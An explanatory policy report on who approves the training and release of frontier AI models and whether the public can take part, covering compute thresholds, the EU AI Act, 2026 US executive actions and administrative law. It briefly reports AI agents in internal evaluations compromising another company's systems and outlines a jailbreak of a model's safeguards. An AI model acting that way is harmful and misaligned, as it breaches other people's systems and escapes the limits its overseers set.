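# Public participation in decisions to approve the training or release of frontier AI models

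## What is being approved, and what would make public participation meaningful?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models have mostly decided for themselves when to train one and when to offer it to customers. Several governments now want notice of such plans or access to the model beforehand, and some proposals would make the company wait for an approval. An approval here is a public authority's decision that a company may train a model, use it in-house or release it, whether or not it is called a licence. Public participation means people outside both the company and the authority taking part in that decision, typically by sending written comments beforehand. Agencies in many fields routinely take comments on permits. It is less clear that taking comments would achieve anything for frontier models,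 because outsiders may not hear of the decision in time and much of the evidence is technical and unpublished.

### What the law counts as a frontier model

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular way. A training run adjusts those numbers by exposing the model to data. Most of the computing has traditionally gone into a long first stage called pre-training. The developer then refines the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

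"Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, not the speed of the machines. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 26,000 such chips twenty weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

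US texts usually set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general and adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA legislation database, *California SB 53*, 2025). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for its reporting duty, but set it at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The EU's threshold is 10^25. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model above that level is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below it.

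The tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds affects which models they cover. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

Belfield says that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained, or even after it is in use. This makes it hard to define a frontier model by its capabilities, although that would be more natural than defining it by compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler add that compute costs little to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that a compute threshold spares small firms because compute rises with cost. Compute also tracks capability to some extent. The "scaling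 laws" that researchers have fitted to past models relate more compute to lower prediction error, which tends to go with greater capability.

The qualifier "to some extent" matters. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed threshold corresponds to greater capability over time. Post-training is a second problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In most cases they knew of in 2024, it used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Partly for that reason, they would leave post-training out of the compute count, whereas SB 53 includes it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines the concern that developers could spread a large run over scattered hardware, making it harder for an authority to detect.

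Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate roles. An outsider who knows only that a model has passed 10^26 operations can conclude only that it was expensive. Outsiders do not always have even this information. The US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified cyber benchmark to determine which models it covers, as Latham & Watkins explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

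### Three points at which approval could attach

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a company must demonstrate safety before it is allowed to proceed. They apply the idea to training a model, releasing its parameters for download, and providing access through the company's own servers. Internal use should be included too. An authority would face a different question and have different evidence at each of these points.

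Before training there is no model to test, so the authority would have to judge a forecast of how capable the model is likely to be, whether the company can protect the model from theft, and what tests the company will run during training. The main argument for intervening this early, made in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), is that somebody may steal or leak a model before its release, so a licence for release alone could come too late. The paper proposes reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looks inadequate.

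Internal use begins when the developer puts a finished or half-finished model to work inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. The authority could now look at evaluations, which test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It would have to decide which tasks the model may take on, which other systems it may access, and who must supervise it. Internal use can also harm people outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. SB 53 partly covers internal use. It requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but it leaves the decision to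 them.

Release means making the model available to people outside the company. The term in SB 53 is "deploy", which excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The EU term, "placing on the market", can cover even a model that a provider uses only in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect the rights of people in the Union, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An authority deciding on release would have more evidence than at either of the other two points, and would have to ask whether the model together with its safeguards is acceptably safe for a given form of access. The form matters a great deal because a company can shut off access through its own servers but cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded.

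As a model is developed, evidence about it accumulates but fewer options remain open. People who could comment only on its release would therefore have the most evidence but quite possibly the least opportunity to change anything. By then the company has spent its money and may have been using the model internally for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want the record to include the earlier ones that made it inevitable.

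### Proposals to approve training runs

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get approval to train a model, but it does require them to notify the European Commission of certain models. The Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks from when its model meets the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or from when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can apply early because developers allocate computing power in advance, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* observes. The law firm Freshfields concludes in *EU AI Act unpacked* that notice may be due before training is complete. In the same filing, the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk after all. The notice and any such argument go only to the Commission. Under Article 52, the public gets a list of the models with systemic risk, which the Commission must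 publish and keep current while protecting trade secrets.

Belfield describes how such notice could develop into a requirement for approval. Companies would first tell the government about their planned runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants already write safety cases. Eventually, particular runs could need a regulator's approval before they start, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches do now. The regulator could refuse if the company failed to show that the risk was low enough. Belfield also describes a "release gate" at the end of the process, where the regulator could authorise release based on independent tests or require more tests, safeguards or post-training.

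*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes an approval process in which a new agency would first determine whether a project is significant enough for a certification board to oversee. The developer would then prepare a Training Authorization Application containing a full specification of the model's architecture and training data, the number of operations it plans to use, and a timeline through pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers can save intermediate versions of a model during a run, so the authority could see test results before the run ends. An application like this would contain nearly all the information an expert commenter or a competitor could want.

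A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is stricter still. Training runs above a "Monitored Threshold" would need written approval from inspectors before they start, could use only techniques on an approved list, and would have to stop if monitoring found worrying capabilities. The parties would ban training above a higher threshold, with some exceptions.

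These proposals disagree widely about where to set thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, only four of which name any thresholds. Among those four, the level at which training becomes illegal varies a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of the four also have a lower tier for licensing or monitoring, which starts between 10^22 and 10^25. Two of the four would ban training runs above the level at which the EU now only requires notice. Much of this disagreement must come from different views of how large the danger is and how much progress is worth giving up to avoid it, not only from disputes about engineering.

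### Five steps, and three kinds of weight

Public participation in an approval involves five steps. People need notice that a decision is pending and enough information to judge it. They then comment, the authority responds, and a court can review whether it responded properly. A failure at an early step tends to weaken the later ones, because people cannot comment on an application they have not heard of, and a court has little basis for faulting the authority's response if no public objection is on file.

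California's SB 53 creates no approval process, but its disclosure rules show how the public can lack the information or time it needs to participate. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public may get the information with no time to respond before the model is deployed. For internal use, the developer sends its summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The statute exempts those reports from the state's public records law, so the public gets neither the information nor time to respond.

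Court review should also be checked for who can request it. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that US courts expect of a licensing scheme that restrains speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. All of these protect the applicant. They don't automatically help a resident or a rival scientist who thinks the authority was too generous, and the requirement for prompt decisions may well shorten the time for comment.

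A comment that reaches the authority can carry weight in three ways. It has legal weight if the authority could lose in court for not answering it. It has evidential weight if it adds a fact or finds an error, as when a virologist notices that a biological test left out the step on which amateurs usually fail. Its political weight depends on who is speaking and how many of them there are. A comment can have one kind of weight without the others. Ten thousand identical letters may worry a minister but contain nothing an evaluator could use, while the virologist's two pages might change the safety assessment even where no law requires a reply. An authority can also meet its legal duty by answering a point carefully and then do what it had already planned.

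### The test, and two answers to it

From here on, participation is called meaningful if people hear of the decision while it is still open, can test the reasons for it, have the time and skill to do so, and get a reasoned answer that someone can enforce. English courts apply similar principles to public consultation. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues give a similar account of institutional control over AI, which they say requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. Such control is stronger than participation, because a controller can stop the system and a commenter cannot. But their warning about timing also applies to participation. If an organisation logs a challenge only after the fact, the record shows that it heard the dissent, but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

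One view is that the public cannot meet this test without the technical evidence, and that comment made without it has no substance. People who have not seen the evaluations can say only whether they trust the company. The authority can reply that it has considered all the material, and no outsider can show otherwise.

The opposing answer is that the most important questions in an approval are not technical. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Legislators chose the number 50 rather than deriving it from an evaluation. Without seeing a single test result, anyone can argue that it should be five, or that it matters who the victims are and whether they stood to gain anything from the model. But the first answer looks much stronger on the question of whether a particular model is likely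 to cross that threshold.

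## Who decides today whether a frontier model is released, and what is the public told?

In the summer of 2026, US officials decided when three frontier models could reach the public: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law setting up an approval process, and officials did not ask the public for comments. Most people learned of the decisions from the companies or reporters.

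### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Much of it concerns cyber defence, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

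The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "trusted partners," who get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer can help choose the partners, and the public launch may come after they get the model.

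Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A later clause rules out any right enforceable against the government in court. The order does not provide for public notice or comment on a model. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has to make them public.

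Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. But the compute threshold in President Biden's order was public. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US benchmark with the EU's publicly available criteria.

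### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models that customers were already using. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including to foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

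Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for something, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Export-control law also exempts the bureau from most of the usual public procedure. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on June 16.

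Even other departments had little part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal sign-off.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

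A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all, since the user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this would probably not be enough. With much effort, engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the bureau's rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

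Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. It could point to a direct loss because it had been using the model. Someone who merely thought the government had been too strict or too lenient would have had a harder time bringing a case.

The technical basis for the order is still in dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the demonstration turned up a few minor vulnerabilities,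 all already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But outside security researchers could have checked its claim about GPT-5.5 within days if the government had described the method to them. Their comments would have been useful evidence whether or not the check supported the claim.

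Officials do seem to have listened to one outsider. Mayer Brown cites public reporting that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised the concerns. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to the committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If the reports are right, an outsider's technical evidence helped start the process, but it came from a very large company with access to the White House.

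The government then relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he says the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and he had found the safeguards appropriate. He also mentions, without elaborating, that Anthropic committed to working with the government on protocols and standards. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

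Lutnick wrote in the June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" (quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). According to Fortune (2026), he said on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. These statements give his conclusions but would not help an outsider judge whether the original danger was real or whether Anthropic had removed it.

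### GPT-5.6 and the silence of the testing centre

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request, with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. Semafor described the request as one to limit the model to government-approved users, which suggests more government control than OpenAI's wording does. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

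No official order forced OpenAI to wait. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the process had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Good circumstantial evidence supports this. The request came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to shut off its models, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, so nobody can be sure what would have happened if it had refused.

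During the same weeks the public lost its main official source of test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works with companies to evaluate models before release and used to publish findings. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. When Kessler was asked who had analysed the risks of Anthropic's models, he said this was CAISI's job, so the government was relying on the expertise of a centre that could no longer publish its findings.

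The halt drew criticism from the president's own party. Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In his letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he noted that CAISI's public research had exposed security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wanted researchers and businesses to have such findings so that they could avoid unsafe products. He argued from competitiveness and did not mention a commenter's right to see the evidence, but publication would serve both.

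The voluntary framework was ready by the August deadline. The Next Web reported on August 3 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | Notice to the public | Published reasons |
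|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified threshold and voluntary framework, ordered June 2 and due August 1 | NSA director for the threshold; Treasury, NSA and CISA for the framework | Executive order citing no specific statute | The order itself, but not the threshold or framework | General statement of purpose in the order |
| Pause in CAISI's public reports, known from June 9 | Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, according to press reports | None stated | Press report | None beyond a spokeswoman's general remark |
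| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Secretary | 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) | None beforehand; Anthropic announced the order | Legal grounds in a confidential letter, without details of the danger |
| Mythos 5 for listed organisations, June 26 | Commerce Secretary | Export-control powers | None beforehand | Brief finding on safeguards; no criteria for choosing the organisations |
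| End of the export controls, June 30 | Commerce Secretary | Export-control powers | None beforehand | General reference to Anthropic's undertakings |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None stated | OpenAI's announcement at launch | No published criteria |
| Clearance of GPT-5.6, July 8 | Trump administration | None stated | Press report | No published criteria |

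### The September accord and the months after it

On September 29 the White House agreed on a set of voluntary safety commitments with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, concern how the companies supervise themselves.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates set at a December 3 meeting, citing a White House statement. By the end of 2026, each company is to have a team of its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for internal controls by then, partly to keep models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

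Of these items, only the process for internal controls includes a promise to announce anything. None of the milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's or board committee's findings, and none gives outsiders a say in whether a particular model is released. An auditor's report could still be useful to the public if the company chose to release it. The Associated Press noted in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the administration had not explained how it would monitor what the companies did under the accord.

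Decisions about AI safety also moved closer to the president. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. By mid-October it had begun work to a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November it was still not publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual allocation was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

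Congress may get more information from the administration in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs promise to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Hearings could reveal reasons the administration has kept private, but probably well after the release in question. Several bills would change the process itself.

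### The European Commission's powers

In the EU, the rules for such decisions are in published law. The AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties against them. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

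So the Commission can do much of what Lutnick did in June, but on grounds that anyone can read beforehand. Outsiders still have only a small role. Under Article 89, a company that builds its own AI system on a model can file a reasoned complaint against the model's provider. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists, whom the Commission selects, can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model.

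Residents and campaign groups have no matching right before the Commission. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Act does not require the Commission to hold a public comment period before it orders a recall or decides that none is needed. The provider does have procedural rights, under Article 94. A well-informed critic would therefore do best to persuade a member of the scientific panel, or a company with a right to complain, to take up the concern.

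### Secrecy and speed

The US government's case rests on national security. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters describe concern in Washington that military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. If someone has found a way to make a widely available model write working attacks, others can use it during a month of public comment, and they could learn the method from a notice that explained it. The Congressional Research Service adds that holding sensitive details about models in federal systems may attract attackers. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

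Some of the critics accept much of this. De Mooy, who sits on the advisory board of the Ethical Tech Project, calls security review before release reasonable in principle. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

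Conner objects that an official who need not publish criteria can favour friends and punish enemies. He imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. A court ruling lends some support to his worry about retaliation. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security" does not give the government unlimited power to punish and retaliate. Her ruling was about a different department and a different measure, so it does not prove a bad motive behind the June letter, but it does make it harder for the administration to ask people to take its reasons on trust.

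Secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published. Amos Toh, senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. People without a security clearance could have a lot to contribute on these subjects.

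The argument from urgency is much stronger for some of these decisions than for others. Fable 5 was already in use on June 12, so attackers could have exploited any real flaw while officials deliberated. GPT-5.6 was not yet generally available, so holding it back for a few more weeks of comment would have lost OpenAI money and made its customers wait, but it would not have left a dangerous model in circulation. The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, which is long enough to take comments on at least the unclassified parts.

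De Mooy proposes to keep the tests secret and publish the rules around them. She points out that the government long did this for encryption, publishing the key lengths that triggered export controls but keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it would publish the categories of capability that lead to a review, a maximum length for the review and a written rationale for each outcome. If a review wasn't finished in time, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a defined legal power and stated its basis. The public would get yearly figures on completed reviews and prompt notice of any restriction.

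Most of that could be done without revealing how to attack anything, but the threshold is difficult. An engineer can read a key length off a specification, whereas someone has to test a model to find out whether it can break into a hospital's network. Publishing a threshold precise enough for a developer or a commenter to apply might therefore require revealing part of the test.

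## When does the law give the public a right to comment?

De Mooy's split between public rules and secret tests has a rough counterpart in US administrative law. A federal agency usually has to take public comments before it makes a general rule, but usually doesn't have to before it decides one company's case. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets both defaults. Congress can add to the Act's requirements or remove them in a particular field, and it has removed almost all of them for export controls.

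### General rules and individual cases

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, section 553 of the APA requires an agency making a rule to publish a notice that cites its legal authority and either sets out the proposed rule or describes the issues. The agency must then let interested people submit written data, views or arguments, consider them, and include a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose in the final rule. Commenters need no technical qualifications. Courts have added duties, such as disclosing the studies behind a proposal.

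Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which roughly means that people could have anticipated it. The Department gives the example of a rule on drones. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked whether drones should report their altitude by both air pressure and GPS, and then required GPS alone. A drone user sued, but the court upheld the rule in 2022 because the question had given people a fair chance to comment on GPS. By the same logic, an agency that proposed a threshold of 10^26 training operations and asked about lower figures could probably adopt 10^25, but it could hardly switch to a secret cyber benchmark without inviting comment again.

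The APA treats licensing as adjudication. Its definition of a licence includes permits, certificates and other approvals, so a decision that a company may train or release a particular model would almost certainly count as licensing. Adjudications resemble trials only where another statute calls for a hearing on the record. The APA prescribes very little procedure for the others.

Where no formal hearing is required, most of the Administrative Procedure Act's rules for licensing are in sections 555 and 558. They protect the company more than its critics. Section 555 lets an interested person appear before an agency, so far as the orderly conduct of business permits. A security researcher could use this to send a letter about a model, but the agency need not announce the application or invite letters. Section 558 requires an agency to handle licence applications within a reasonable time and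 with due regard for the people affected. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must normally warn the holder and give it a chance to comply.

The Supreme Court showed how limited these requirements are in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990). The corporation, a federal insurer of private pensions, had ordered the steelmaker LTV to take back pension plans that the insurer had taken over. LTV objected that it had not seen the material behind the decision or had an adequate chance to answer it. The Court held that the APA required neither. The APA did not give these rights even to the company that had to obey the order, so a member of the public can't expect them when an agency decides someone else's application.

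The usual justification for the difference is that a general rule resembles a statute, so everyone it might affect should have a say, while an individual case depends on facts about one party. That makes sense for a disability pension claim, but much less for a frontier model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as already deployed to "hundreds of millions of people" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). So a decision about one model can affect more people than most general rules do.

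The small number of developers can also weaken the public's position in rulemaking. Section 553 doesn't require a published notice if the agency names everyone subject to the rule and they receive notice directly, as the U.S. Department of Transportation mentions in a footnote. An agency could easily name every company that trains models above 10^26 operations, whereas naming everyone subject to a rule on restaurants would be impractical.

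### Exceptions to the duty to take comments

Even a general rule is exempt from section 553 to the extent that it involves a military or foreign affairs function, according to the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Officials could argue that a rule to keep cyber capabilities from foreign military intelligence fits this exception. That argument would be harder to make for a rule about whether a model gives American teenagers dangerous medical advice. The words "to the extent" suggest that an agency with a mixed rule should still take comments on the domestic part.

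The exception has long had critics. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, pointed out in 1973 that agencies already had the authority to take comments on such rules, and urged them to do so where appropriate. *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, accepts that procedures should not unduly restrict an agency, but also gives weight to the public's interest in being involved early. On this view, an agency that needs to keep one part of a rule secret should withhold that part and still take comments on the rest.

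An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It has to state its reasons in the rule, so a court can review them. Good cause would be fairly easy to show if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, but difficult to show for a threshold that takes effect six months later. The agency could take comments during those months while companies prepare.

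Section 553 doesn't require comment on interpretative rules or general statements of policy either. An agency could publish a list of factors it will consider when reviewing a model and state that the list isn't binding. A developer that expects to need the agency's goodwill may follow the list anyway. Voluntary agreements give the public even less opportunity to comment, because the agency makes neither a rule nor an order. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and the framework ordered in June 2026 were voluntary.

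### Export controls

The June 12 letter to Anthropic rested on a law with a much broader exemption. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts export-control functions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA, with two exceptions set out elsewhere in the law. Section 551 contains definitions, and sections 553 to 559 cover the procedures for rulemaking and adjudication. Sections 701 to 706 contain the general right to challenge an agency in court and the standards the court applies. The equivalent provision for arms, set out in ATF's *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, lists only the sections on rulemaking and adjudication.

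The previous export-control law had the same exemption, but Congress also declared in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* that it intended control regulations to be issued first as proposals, where practicable, with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment". Section 4821 has no such passage. It does require the president to notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the export regulations, and to explain why. This requirement apparently wouldn't apply to a letter to a single company, because such a letter doesn't amend the regulations.

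Yet one law that Lutnick's letter cited does require public comment. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, describes two stages. Under subsection (a), several departments together identify technologies essential to national security, through a process that must "include a notice and comment period". Under subsection (b), the Commerce Secretary controls the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may do this through interim controls, for example by informing one person that an export now needs a licence.

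The Bureau of Industry and Security has asked for public comment before. In November 2018 it sought views on the criteria for identifying emerging technologies, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). It separately asked how to define and identify foundational technologies. Both requests gave outsiders a chance to influence what the government would later control, though neither concerned the risks of a particular product.

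Read literally, then, section 4817 allows the private letter only after the public has had a chance to comment on the technology. Mayer Brown's account of the June letter mentions no earlier identification of frontier models. If there was none, section 4817 seems a weak basis for the letter. The department could reply that the statute describes an "ongoing" process and doesn't say how specific an identification must be, so an earlier, broader round of comment was enough. It could also rely on its other legal basis, the regulation on military-intelligence users.

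The requirement to take comments may also be hard to enforce. Section 4821 exempts the part of the law that contains section 4817 from the APA, so someone who thinks the government skipped the comment period cannot sue under the APA, the usual basis for such a lawsuit. The APA also doesn't settle questions that section 4817 leaves open, such as whether the agency must respond to comments. Section 4817 also provides for an advisory committee on emerging technology, but exempts it from several requirements of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including those on open meetings.

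Speed is the main argument for such letters. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a letter lets the bureau impose a licence requirement at once, without the delay of rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters before adopting broader, public restrictions. If a public rule follows soon, the public loses its say only temporarily, but the Anthropic controls ended without one. S&P Global reported that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters.

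### Rights that other laws add

Congress can require comment on individual decisions, and often does for pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, permitting authorities must give public notice and take comments on each operating permit for a large source of pollution. People who commented can then seek review in state court. Nuclear licensing also has public hearings. Congress could write similar provisions into a law on frontier models, but without them the APA's defaults would apply.

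The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies across federal agencies, but it may only partly solve this problem. It requires an environmental impact statement for a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court limited what such a statement must cover. A federal board had approved a railway in Utah without fully studying the extra oil drilling and refining it might encourage. The Court held that the board did not have to study the effects of those separate projects, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews.

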